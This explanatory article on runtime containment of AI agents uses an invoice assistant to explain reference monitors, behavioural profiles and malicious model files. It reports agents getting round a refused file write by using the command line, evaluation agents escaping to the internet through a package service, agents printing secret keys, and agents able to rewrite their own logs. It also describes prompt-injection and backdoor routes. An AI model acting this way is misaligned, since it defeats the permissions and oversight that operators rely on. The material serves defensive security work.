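# Runtime containment of AI components: behavioural profiles, deviation handling and blast radius

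## What runtime containment is and what it protects against

Runtime containment means using controls outside an AI model to restrict what the model and the software around it can do while they run. It belongs more to computer security than to machine learning, and most of its tools are decades old: restricted user accounts, firewalls, activity logs, and sandboxes, which are environments where a program can reach only a chosen part of the machine. The need for them grew when developers began to connect language models to files, databases and command lines. A language model alone only produces text, but it becomes an agent when software lets it choose actions and carries them out, usually in a loop. These actions can include deleting a folder or sending an email.

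*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found that 65 were missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as separate privilege levels and tamper-proof logs. By default, anything the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent.

### The parts of an AI component

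A company runs a deployed model as part of an AI component, which also includes the loader, serving process, agent program and tools through which the model acts.

Suppose a company builds an invoice assistant for its accounts department. The company downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, from a public hub. It gives the model separate tools to read a folder of incoming invoices, query the supplier database, and draft payments for an accountant to release or reject. The assistant can also reach an internal package mirror, a server where the company keeps copies of public software libraries.

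| Part | In the invoice assistant | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The downloaded file of trained parameters | The disk, and the public hub it came from |
| Loading framework | The library that reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory | The host's files, plus any code that the file format allows to run |
| Serving process | The program that takes in text and returns the model's output | Memory, processors and a network port |
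| Agent program | The loop that sends invoices to the model and turns its output into tool calls | Everything its user account can open, including the package mirror |
| Tools | The invoice reader, the supplier query and the payment writer | The invoice folder, the supplier database and the payment system |
| Credentials | The passwords and keys with which the tools log in | Every system that accepts them |

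The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), covers much of the same material and links different failures to different components. For example, a tool with network access can leak data, and a plugin with file access and poor input checks can let an attacker run code on the host.

Credentials need particular care because whoever holds one can use it without the rest of the component. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Under each, a process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user, and programs often keep their keys in these variables. When asked to read such a key, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked the key every time, but this was the model's behaviour and no mechanism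 enforced it. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, guidance from a software security foundation, recommends keeping credentials in a separate store outside the agent's sandbox.

### Five ways a component goes wrong

Some formats for saving models, including Python's pickle, allow arbitrary code to run when a framework loads the file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) counted around 45,000 repositories on five hosting platforms that execute code during loading. That code is not necessarily malicious, so the count measures exposure rather than actual attacks. Scanners catch some malicious files, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, warns that others still reach popular platforms without triggering security checks.

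The first visible effect occurs during loading, before anyone has typed a prompt, when the loader starts another program, opens a file far from the model's own folder, or connects to an outside address. These actions stand out because loading is a narrow job. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes it as reading the model from storage and rebuilding it in memory, and separates it from inference (answering inputs) and training.

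Backdoored weights are harder to notice. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in the weights that appears only on a chosen trigger. Until then the model performs normally, and the weights can be backdoored even if the file format is safe. In the invoice assistant, the trigger might be a phrase on an invoice, and the first visible effect would be a strange tool call or a wrong draft payment on that invoice, perhaps months after deployment. If the draft names a real supplier and a plausible sum, the component is allowed to create it, so containment will not block it.

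In prompt injection, the attack arrives in the input and the model's weights are unaltered. For example, an invoice contains text that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. This works because the company's instructions, the user's request and the invoice all reach the same model, which cannot reliably tell them apart. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. For the invoice assistant, the first visible effect is a tool call that the task does not explain, such as a query for every supplier's bank details when the invoice concerns only one.

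Tools often run as separate programs, called tool servers, and an attacker may compromise one of these instead of the model. The model can then work as intended and still draft a payment to the wrong account, because the supplier database tool returned a false account number. Li and colleagues tested how readily agents accept a tool's answer. A false date planted in a note changed no action in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock, but when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. The first visible effect of a compromised server is therefore more likely to appear in the server than in the model. The server may send traffic to an unfamiliar address, or its answers or description may change without a software release to explain the change.

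The remaining route needs no attacker. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the agent's workspace. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through its command line instead, in four of them after the refusal. OWASP calls acting outside the permitted boundary "agent escape", and its guidance cites a 2026 case in which OpenAI's evaluation agents used an internal package service to get unauthorised internet access. The invoice assistant's package mirror is the same kind of service. On this route, the first visible effect is either a refused request followed by a different request with the same purpose, or an unusual use of an ordinary service, such as an upload to a mirror meant for downloads.

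### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Containment rests on two principles from the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of one of them, least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The principle limits damage from accidents as well as attacks, so it applies to all five routes even when nobody knows which one is under way. In the invoice assistant, the invoice reader gets read access to one folder, the payment writer gets a credential that can create drafts but not release them, and the mirror allows downloads but not uploads.

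Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as allowing a borrowed program to use data while the system ensures that it cannot release the information. This definition fits a downloaded model rather well, but current agents are far from confined in this sense. When the agents that Li and colleagues tested started sub-agents to share the work, each sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, regardless of what its own part of the task required. This held in all 45 runs.

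A reference monitor holds the component to its permissions. The idea dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force was less worried about outsiders than about users with legitimate access who wrote their own programs. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against what its user may do. An AI component is in a similar position to those users, since it already has access and nobody can fully predict its requests.

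A reference monitor has to meet three conditions:

- It is always invoked, so that no route to the resource avoids the check.
- It is tamper-proof, so that the program under control cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The US government's catalogue of security controls still contains these conditions, in the control that Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor* reproduces. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) translates them into a threat model for agents. The attacker may know the tools and the policy, and may influence what the agent reads, but cannot bypass the monitor or change the policy. A proof can assume these limits on the attacker, but a company has to enforce them, and the experiments of Li and colleagues show how easily a deployment falls short. The Gemini CLI check covered the file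 tool but not the command line, so it was not always invoked. With permission checks switched off, all three agents could also write to their own settings files, although the researchers did not establish that the agents would adopt the changes.

Many companies would start with a simpler measure, writing "never pay a supplier who is not in the database" into the model's instructions. This is not least privilege, because it removes no permission and the payment writer's credential works as before. It also fails every condition for a reference monitor. The model may not follow the instruction, hostile text in the invoices can override it because both are part of the model's input, and nobody can inspect the neural network well enough to verify its effect.

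Li and colleagues argue for this conclusion but did not measure how often such instructions fail. A well-worded instruction may work most of the time, but that is a poor basis for deciding what a compromised component can do, because the attacker chooses the circumstances.

### How containment differs from training and filtering

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to rank their operator's instructions above text from elsewhere. This training makes a model less likely to request a harmful action, while containment determines what happens when it does. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor enforces the rules however the model behaves, provided that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor interprets each one correctly. Those two assumptions are the places to look for a failure.

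In an OWASP example, a user persuades a code-running agent over eight turns to try listing files that it would have refused to touch at the start. The agent's training has failed, but the sandbox blocks access outside one directory, so the command returns nothing.

Filters, by contrast, scan the text that enters or leaves a model for suspicious instructions, personal data or harmful content. A fraudulent draft payment contains none of these and reads like any other draft. A filter is also software with its own dependencies, and the Coalition for Secure AI points out that an attacker who controls it could switch off protection for selected users while everything else appears normal.

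Training and filtering are still needed alongside runtime containment. OWASP acknowledges that an agent with very broad permissions can do harm while staying within them, and that network restrictions cannot stop data from leaving through a service the agent is allowed to use. The backdoor that pays a real supplier a plausible sum also does harm through permitted actions.

### The course of a contained action

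Suppose the invoice assistant has read an invoice, and the model outputs a request for a draft payment of €4,200. The agent program sends the request to an enforcement point, the place outside the component where a control intercepts an action before it takes effect. *Kairos* (2026), a design for securing agents, places its monitor at this point on the host machine, where it handles every incoming and outgoing event.

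Next comes the check. The enforcement point compares the request with the declared behavioural profile, a machine-checkable statement of what the component may do. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* writes the monitor as a function of the intercepted event *e* and the trace *τ* of events so far, under a set of rules *C*:

M(e, τ) = Allow(e) if *e* is admissible under *C* given *τ*; otherwise Deny(e, reason).

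The trace matters because a payment that is fine on its own may be the fortieth to the same account that morning. The monitor's environment supplies the time of each event, which is sensible because agents readily accept a false time from a tool. The function does not take the model's intentions as an input.

This scheme either allows or denies an action. *Kairos* adds a third option, holding the action, because a monitor often cannot establish where a request came from or what the user wanted. A monitor that can only allow or deny will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. Holding suits some actions better than others. A change to stored data can wait in a staging area, but a message to an outside party cannot be undone once it is sent. The company's choice to have the assistant write drafts follows the same logic.

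The enforcement point then records the request and the decision. Qi and colleagues list audit logs among the core components of an agent, but a log that the agent can change is weak evidence. Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own session transcripts when Li and colleagues switched off the permission checks. All three agents they tested also loaded a forged entry as if the user had typed it when resuming a session. Li and colleagues therefore call for a log outside the agent that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

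The response comes last. An allowed action proceeds. After a refusal, *Kairos* requires the monitor to tell the agent, which might otherwise continue as though the payment existed. The wording of that message matters too. In one test by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's monitor wrongly blocked a harmless action on a test file, and its message said the agent could try another tool.

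## The declared behavioural profile

Someone must write a profile before an enforcement point can compare requests with it. For the invoice assistant, this means deciding what counts as an action, which actions the work requires, and who has the final say when the assistant's developer and the company's security team disagree.

### From allowed actions to allowed sequences

At its simplest, a profile is a set *A* of allowed actions, each of which pairs an operation with its attributes:

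a = (operation, attributes)

Reading model.pt and reading the machine's password file are the same operation, but they are different actions because their attributes differ. A loader does not need to read the password file. A component complies with its profile if every action it takes is in *A*. The enforcement point blocks any other action, so the profile works as an allowlist.

Some useful rules depend on what happened earlier. *Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) describes a policy under which a program may delete a file only if it created that file. The enforcement point must allow the program to delete report.tmp in a run where it created the file, and refuse in a run where it did not. The fuller definition therefore treats a profile as a set *P* of allowed sequences of actions, or traces. After a trace *τ*, the enforcement point allows an action *a* if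 *τ* followed by *a* is also in *P*. A plain set of allowed actions is the special case in which those actions may occur in any order and any number of times.

Nobody could write *P* out in full, because it usually contains infinitely many sequences. A practical profile is a short list of tests that the enforcement point applies to the next action and to its record of earlier ones. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* uses five:

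- The target, such as a file or a network address, lies within the agreed scope.
- The operation and its attributes match an allowed entry.
- They match no forbidden entry, since forbidden entries take precedence.
- The running totals stay within their budgets.
- Every declared transfer of data goes to a permitted destination.

Only the budget test needs the earlier trace. For each resource *r*, such as money or the number of requests, it adds the cost of the new action *e* to the costs of all earlier actions and compares the sum with a limit *B*(*r*):

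cost_r(e) + Σ_j cost_r(e_j) ≤ B(r)

Suppose the company caps drafts at €150,000 a day and the assistant has already drafted €146,500. Another draft for €4,200 would bring the total to €150,700, so the enforcement point refuses it, although it would have allowed the same draft at the start of the day. The formula describes a total that never resets, so a daily cap also needs a rule about time, which the paper's proofs do not cover.

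### What a profile can bound

Host entries, the most familiar kind, list the files a process may read or write and the programs it may start. Network entries list the destinations a component may contact. An entry that names a web domain restricts less than it appears to, because the domain's owner decides which machine the name points to and could choose a private address inside the company. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* therefore translates names into numerical addresses before enforcement, rejects private addresses unless the operator has listed them, and keeps the result fixed for a set interval.

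Entries about tools can be more precise, because a tool's arguments have a business meaning. When the payment writer contacts the payment system, the operating system can detect only encrypted traffic to a known address, but a check on the tool call can read the supplier, amount and account number. A rule that lets an agent fetch web pages but not submit forms likewise works only if the enforcement point can read the request before it is encrypted.

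Sekar and colleagues point out that a profile written at a higher level is harder to enforce securely. Allowing a program to use the function that looks up network names is clearer than allowing it to contact a particular address on port 53. But when a program arrives without its source code, a monitor cannot in general intercept every function call securely, while it can intercept every request to the operating system. A profile can only use terms that its enforcement point can observe, so a deployment often needs more than one enforcement point.

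Data-flow entries specify where a kind of information may go. The company might allow suppliers' bank details to reach the payment system and no other outside service. Checking an action against these entries relies on labels that the tools attach to data. If a tool omits the label, or the agent copies an account number into a free-text note, a forbidden transfer passes the check.

Profile entries on output format can narrow that gap. If each tool call must have fixed fields and the invoice number may have at most 12 characters, there is little room to hide a list of bank details. The format check still cannot detect an amount that is well-formed but wrong.

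### Ancestors of the profile

Sekar and colleagues studied a problem similar to that of a company with a downloaded model. In 2003, people were installing document viewers, games and file-sharing programs from sources they did not fully trust. A digital signature could show that a program came from a trusted producer, but did not help when the producer was unknown. A monitor could ask the user to approve each new access, but the user could not know whether one more permission would let the program finish or only lead to another request.

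Their solution was to have the producer ship the program with a summary of its security-relevant behaviour. They call this summary a model, but it is a diagram of the requests that the program makes to the operating system, known as system calls, and of the order in which they can occur. The user supplies a separate policy. If *B* stands for the set of possible behaviours, the program is safe for this user when

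B(program) ⊆ B(model) ⊆ B(policy)

An automated tool checks the right-hand inclusion before the program runs and reports all conflicts at once. The left-hand inclusion is harder to check in advance, because the producer may have made a mistake or lied. A monitor therefore enforces it at run time and stops the program if it departs from the model.

Operating systems adopted simpler versions. AppArmor, a Linux security module, confines a program to the file paths and other resources in its profile. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the profile. On Android, an app's developer lists the capabilities it may need, such as the camera or the contacts, in a manifest, and the user grants the sensitive ones separately. A manifest alone is too coarse for an AI component. Android's internet permission, for example, covers the whole internet, but the invoice assistant needs a runtime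 permission for each destination.

*Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) applies the idea of a declared profile to connected devices. This internet standard, RFC 8520, lets a device give the network a web address where the manufacturer publishes a description of the device's normal traffic. A light bulb, for example, needs to contact the one service through which its owner's phone controls it, but has no reason to contact a printer. The description can also use general classes such as "my controller", which the local network replaces with actual addresses.

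RFC 8520 excludes general-purpose computers because their manufacturers cannot predict their network traffic. Similarly, the publisher of an open-weight model does not know whether it will read invoices or write software. The invoice assistant, however, has a narrow job. The publisher can describe what loading the model file requires, but whoever connects the model to its tools has to supply the rest of the profile. RFC 8520 allows a similar arrangement, since its "manufacturer" may be the firm that integrates a product.

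### Model cards and bills of materials

In a model card, a developer describes a model's intended uses, evaluation results and known limitations. A monitor can enforce very little of this. If the card for the invoice model lists 93% accuracy in extracting totals and includes a warning against use for legal advice, a monitor cannot check either statement by watching file access and network connections. The company can approximate the intended use by giving the assistant access only to the invoice folder, but the assistant would still create a draft as usual if it misread a total.

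A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software and their versions. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional ones as static inventories that cannot capture runtime behaviour. The company can use an entry for a networking library to look for known flaws in that version, but not to find out which addresses the serving process will contact.

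The proposed extension adds evidence about which dependencies a program actually uses and how its environment changes, then produces statements about whether a known flaw is exploitable in that setting. Even these statements are advice for people and other tools, and the design deliberately excludes enforcement.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe only the steps a program has taken and can respond only by halting it. Such a monitor must evaluate each run separately because it observes only one at a time. It cannot allow a bad beginning that later steps might repair, because the program might stop before taking them. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never halt that run.

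The policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, rules that some bad thing never happens. If a run *σ* breaks a safety property Γ, there is a point *i* after which nothing can put it right:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

Here σ[..i] means the first *i* steps of the run. "No draft above €10,000" is a safety property, since no later step can undo the violation. "Every invoice eventually gets an answer" is not, because the answer may still come however long the invoice has waited. It becomes a safety property if the company sets a deadline, but halting an assistant that has missed its deadline does not help the supplier much. Schneider presents the result as an upper limit, since no monitor can enforce certain safety properties.

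His example of an enforceable policy forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and refuses every message in the second state. If applied literally, the policy would stop the invoice assistant from contacting the payment system after it read its first invoice. A more usable version would refuse all connections to the package mirror once the assistant has received any bank details.

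That version is also stricter than the company's real aim, which is to stop bank details from leaking. Whether a run leaks information depends on what the assistant would have done with different data. Suppose the assistant asks the mirror for version 1.2 of a library, but would have asked for version 1.3 if a supplier's account number had been different. The request looks harmless, but it reveals something about the number. To detect this, a monitor would have to compare the actual run with runs that never happened. Monitors that claim to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that is enough to prevent them, and they block some harmless runs as a result.

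Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also edit the stream of actions. Their "edit automaton" can suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. It can therefore hold back a series of actions while reporting to the program that they succeeded, and release them only when the series is complete and valid.

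Suppose the company requires a copy of the invoice with every draft. A draft on its own breaks the rule, but adding the copy later fixes the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. If a halting monitor refuses the draft, it blocks every legitimate payment. If it allows the draft, the assistant may crash before adding the copy. An edit automaton holds the draft until the copy arrives, then releases both.

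The proof covers what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. Under such a property, an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid, as when a program completes one transaction after another. The method fails when an action needs an outside system to produce its result. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait to see how the program handles the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. In the invoice assistant, the monitor can hold back a draft in this way but not a supplier query, because the agent needs the answer before it can continue.

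### Three ways to obtain a profile

The profile can be declared by the developer, who knows what the component is for, which neither its code nor its test runs record. But developers forget rare cases, and they have a reason to write broad entries, because these never interrupt a demonstration. A hostile publisher can also declare the permissions that an attack needs.

A tool can instead infer the profile from source code. If the analysis makes no unsound assumptions, the profile covers everything the program can do, including any hidden malicious behaviour. But the profile tends to be too wide, because it may include sequences that could never occur. Sekar and colleagues note that comparing it with the user's policy can then report violations that would never happen.

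Better tools can reduce this error but not eliminate it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* shows that no procedure can decide, for every tool written in a general-purpose programming language, whether the tool will ever attempt a forbidden action. The argument uses a tool that runs an arbitrary computation and attempts the forbidden action only if the computation finishes. A procedure that could always classify such tools would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

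Inferring a profile from code is even less precise for agents. The agent program passes on whatever tool name and arguments the model produces, so an analysis of its code would show only that the agent may call any tool with any arguments. The model's weights determine the actual call, and the analysis does not cover them. The method suits ordinary software such as tool servers. AgentBound, an access-control system, generates manifests for these servers from code.

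The third way is to record benign runs and allow what they contain, as MOAT does to set boundaries for model files. Sekar and colleagues also did this in their implementation because their source-code analysis was not yet mature. Their tool records each system call and the place in the program that made it, then joins these places into a diagram of possible sequences.

A profile built this way tends to be too narrow. If the test runs contain no credit notes, the monitor will stop the assistant when the first one arrives. The check before deployment can also miss a violation, since a program may satisfy the company's policy in every recorded run and break it in an unrecorded one. The monitor still stops the violation when it occurs, so the company is protected, though it loses the interrupted work. A narrow profile is useful when the model is backdoored, because benign runs are unlikely to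 contain the trigger, so the profile will probably leave out any unusual action that the trigger causes.

Observation can also produce entries that are too wide. When the number of file names at one point in the program passes a threshold, the tool built by Sekar and colleagues replaces them with their longest common prefix. If the assistant reads many files from /srv/invoices/ and one from /srv/payroll/ during the observed runs, the common prefix is /srv/, and the new entry allows it to read everything under /srv/.

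These errors differ enough that the methods can correct each other. The company could start from the developer's declaration and run the assistant on several months of old invoices. Permissions the assistant never used in these runs are candidates for removal, and each refused request points to either a missing entry in the declaration or a fault in the assistant.

### Approval and updates

The party that declares a profile should not be the only one to approve it. In Lear and colleagues' scheme for connected devices, the manufacturer's file contains suggestions, and the local network administrator decides what to apply. In the invoice assistant, the publisher can supply a manifest for loading the model, the developer can draft the remaining entries, and the security team can approve the result. The assistant itself must not be able to edit the profile.

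Several teams may want to help set the limits. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes a root policy for the whole organisation and an operational policy for each use. The operational policy can add requirements but cannot remove or weaken those in the root policy. The accounts team could therefore lower the cap on drafts but not raise it.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* gives a rule for combining two such policies. The combined policy allows only what both allow, forbids what either forbids, and takes the lower of each pair of budgets. This works only if both policies count costs and label data the same way. If one policy counts costs before tax and the other after tax, the lower budget may not be the stricter limit.

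Some actions also need individual approval, as when the accountant releases a payment. Wu and colleagues tie each approval to the exact final action, including the recipient and the amount. If the account number changes after the accountant approves the payment, the approval no longer applies. In each of 100 trials of a small prototype for financial transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval, and exactly one succeeded. They work for a security company and tested their own design, in memory and on a single profile. They claim only that the rules can run as specified, not that a real deployment would be secure.

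After a model update, the enforcement point still enforces the same limits, but the profile may no longer fit the work. The new model may look up a supplier twice where the old one did so once, or it may stop using a permission that an attacker could still exploit.

The company can therefore keep the old profile in force, run the new model on a set of test invoices and review the differences. Making the profile stricter gives the assistant no new permissions, so the main risk is interrupted work. Any change that widens the permissions should go back to the security team. Recording the model file's hash in the profile prevents a replacement file from inheriting these permissions unnoticed.

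RFC 8520 handles changes similarly. When the manufacturer's description changes, the network should update its rules promptly but follow the local organisation's approval process. If the network cannot fetch the description, it should keep using the existing copy for a time and then log the failure.

### Behaviour certificates in A2AS

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format made for AI agents, the behaviour certificate, which lists the tools, files and other resources an agent may use. It might allow an agent to read certain files but write none, or to run only approved commands. The agent's developer can distribute the certificate, or an organisation can inspect the agent and sign its own. Software loaded with the agent then checks tool arguments and resource requests against the certificate.

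The contributors list affiliations including AWS, Cisco, Google and Meta, but the evidence for the certificates is thin. The paper reports no experiments, so it has no figures for how many attacks they stop or how much legitimate work they block. It lists research on a schema for the certificates as a near-term goal, and warns that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security.

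A2AS places the check in the agent's source code and treats independence from external components as a design principle. This makes the check easier to install, but malicious code running in the same process might be able to change or bypass it, and a reference monitor must prevent both.

In one of the paper's examples, an invoice assistant reads a hidden instruction on an invoice and replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's. In response, the certificate restricts the assistant to read-only operation. The restriction stops it from scheduling or approving a payment, but it can still extract the wrong account number and pass it on to a person or another program. Neelou and colleagues also suggest a policy that requires human confirmation of bank accounts, but A2AS puts such policies in the model's input, so they depend on the model following them.

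### The invoice assistant's profile

The company could write the following profile for its own assistant. The last row turns the others into an allowlist.

| Part | Allowed action | Attributes to check | Limit or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | Read a file | The approved model file, identified by its hash | At start-up only |
| Serving process | Accept a request | From the agent program, on one local port | 60 a minute |
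| Agent program | Download a library | An approved name and version, from the package mirror | Before the day's first invoice |
| Agent program | Write or delete a file | Inside /srv/assistant/tmp/ | May delete only files it created |
| Agent program | Call a tool | One of the three tools, with fixed fields and no others | One call at a time |
| Invoice reader | Read a file | A PDF anywhere under /srv/invoices/incoming/ | One open invoice at a time |
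| Supplier query | Look up one supplier | A supplier number that appears on the open invoice | Three per invoice |
| Payment writer | Create a draft | A known supplier, the account number on record, and at most €10,000 | After the invoice and the supplier lookup; one per invoice |
| Payment writer | Add to the day's drafts | The amount and the receiving account | €150,000 in total and five drafts per account |
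| All parts | Pass on bank details | To the serving process or the payment system | At any time |
| All parts | Anything else | None | Refuse |

The enforcement point should look up the account number itself when it checks a draft. If it relied on the number the model received from the supplier query, a compromised tool server could supply a false number and the draft would still match. The lookup makes the enforcement point somewhat larger and gives it its own database credential to protect.

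Writing the supplier entry as "any read from the supplier database" would make it too wide. A single invoice with a hidden instruction could then make the assistant request every supplier's bank details, and the enforcement point would allow the query. The mistake is easy to make because reads change nothing and the wider entry would never block legitimate work. With the entry in the table, a hostile invoice could still list other suppliers' numbers, but the assistant could look up only three.

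An entry for the invoice reader could easily be too narrow. If the company built it from runs recorded in September, and the accounts department files invoices by month, the entry might allow only /srv/invoices/incoming/2026-09/. The assistant would then fail on every invoice filed from 1 October onwards. Someone under pressure to pay suppliers might fix this by allowing all of /srv/, including the payroll folder.

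## Bounding what a model file does to its host

The first entry in the invoice assistant's profile lets the loader read the approved model file at start-up. The entry's hash proves that the file is the one the company chose, but not that it is safe. With many formats, loading a file also runs instructions from it, with all the loader's permissions.

### Why loading a model can run code

In memory, a model consists of arrays of numbers and the layers and settings that connect them. To share a model, a developer serialises it, or writes it to a file from which another program can rebuild it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes code-based formats, which store code objects directly, from data-based formats, which describe the model's structure and leave the loading software to build it.

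Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one at a time. Most create simple objects such as numbers and lists, but some import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Developers rely on this to rebuild complicated objects, for example by calling a function that turns stored data into an array of weights. But the file can name almost any Python function, including one that runs a command on the host.

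Some newer formats avoid this, such as SafeTensors, which stores only the weights. But pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The lower figure covers only new repositories, and the two teams identified pickle files differently, so the gap does not measure how fast pickle use is declining.

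One of the two common defences is a scanner that inspects the file without loading it, usually by looking for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Such lists produce many false alarms because harmless models use some of the same functions. In a test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses for pickle files, flagged 177 of 706 benign models.

A restricted loader instead refuses every function outside a short allowlist. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has used one by default since late 2024. Restricted loading is safer but breaks some legitimate models. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Some library developers have responded by switching the restriction off, so their users depend on scanners again.

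### CVE-2025-1550 and Keras's safe mode

Keras, another framework, recommends a data-based format, .keras, which contains the weights and a settings file that describes the model's layers. Its "safe mode", on by default, blocks a type of layer that can contain Python code. Someone who avoided pickle and left safe mode on could reasonably have thought that loading a stranger's model was safe.

A malicious .keras file could run arbitrary code during loading, even in safe mode, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record, lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10 on an older version of the standard scale and 7.3 on a newer one.

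Digregorio and colleagues, who reported the flaw, traced it to weak checks on the components that a settings file could name. The file needed no code of its own because it could direct Keras to functions already installed on the host. Keras 3.9 limited the permitted components to a list of trusted modules, but the researchers bypassed this limit by misusing functions inside Keras. They also found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when it loaded files in its older format. Keras later fixed both problems. Google's security team nevertheless told the researchers that "models are code" and that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary.

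Scanners did not reliably detect malicious model files either. Several weeks after the flaw became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a demonstration file to Hugging Face with the platform's permission. Only one of the site's four scanners flagged it, and that scanner's developer had recently added rules that cited the flaw. Two attack files in Skops, another data-based format, received the label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format.

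### How MOAT checks a model file

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, a June 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, proposes watching an attack's effects on the host, whereas a scanner has to recognise how the attack is written. Its method, MOAT, runs the model and compares every interaction with the operating system against an allowlist.

One narrow allowlist of this kind can cover thousands of PyTorch models, because they differ mainly in their architecture and weights, and the same framework code loads and runs them all. A shared allowlist would work poorly for software in general. A text editor and a web browser, for example, need such different permissions that the list would have to be very wide.

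MOAT has a separate allowlist, which the paper calls an execution boundary, for each pair of framework and phase. The five allowlists cover loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, but only inference in TensorFlow. Splitting the phases keeps each list short and avoids permitting an action in one phase just because the other needs it.

Suppose the invoice model is a PyTorch file with hidden code that starts a command shell. MOAT would check it as follows:

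1. A program called the orchestrator imports PyTorch and completes the usual set-up, such as checking for a graphics processor. This happens before monitoring begins, so that MOAT does not attribute the framework's own start-up activity to the model.
2. The orchestrator selects the boundary for PyTorch loading. It sends one signal immediately before it calls the loading function and another immediately after, and these mark the start and end of the phase.
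3. Between the signals, the tracer intercepts each system call.
4. The tracer translates the call into an action. This step uses the call's arguments, because one call can have several meanings. On Linux, for example, clone can start either a new thread within the same program or a separate process.
5. The tracer looks for the action in the boundary. Reading the model file is there, but starting a shell is not, so the tracer records a violation along with the call and its arguments.

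The PyTorch loading boundary is short enough to summarise in a table.

| Action | What the boundary allows |
|---|---|
| Read files | The Python installation and the model's own folder |
| Create or change files | PyTorch's temporary loading paths |
| Use devices | Standard output and standard error, where programs print messages |
| Change the process's own state | Any change |
| Read system information | The time |
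| Anything else, including network connections and starting programs | Nothing |

The entries for reading files could still be abused to some extent. If the company kept a password file in the model's folder, the boundary would let the model read it. The boundary for loading Keras models allows a little more, because Keras also reads a few system files and runs uname, a program that prints operating system details.

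### Building the boundaries

The researchers derived the boundaries mostly by observing benign models. They generated 600 models, 100 in each of six categories covering different frameworks and ways of saving a model. They then ran about 1,000 more from Hugging Face to reach parts of the frameworks that the generated models had missed.

Recorded runs can produce entries that are too broad, so an analyst examined each new action as if the model were hostile. The analyst narrowed any proposed entry that an attacker could abuse, for instance by listing individual files, and also checked whether the action belonged to the phase. Frameworks often postpone part of their set-up until they first need it, and the researchers moved around 20 such steps into the orchestrator.

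The finished boundaries have between 4 and 21 entries each. Many entries are shared, so only 27 are distinct. Checking a new action took an experienced analyst between ten minutes and three hours, and the researchers estimate that adding a framework would take one to two working days. The boundaries worked unchanged on two versions each of PyTorch and Keras, although a larger change to a framework could make them outdated.

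### Tests on attacks and public models

The researchers fixed the boundaries before running any attacks. They then tested 31 proof-of-concept attacks, and MOAT detected all of them. Of these, 23 were based on eight published flaws (including CVE-2025-1550), four came from earlier research on TensorFlow, and four used a Keras weakness not yet public at the time. MOAT had no rules written for any of these flaws, so the result supports the claim that it can catch attacks that use new methods.

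The results are weaker evidence about attacks with unusual effects, because the researchers built most of the demonstrations themselves around four goals, such as sending a private file to an outside server or adding a key for remote login. These goals require conspicuous actions that no model needs, so an allowlist should catch them.

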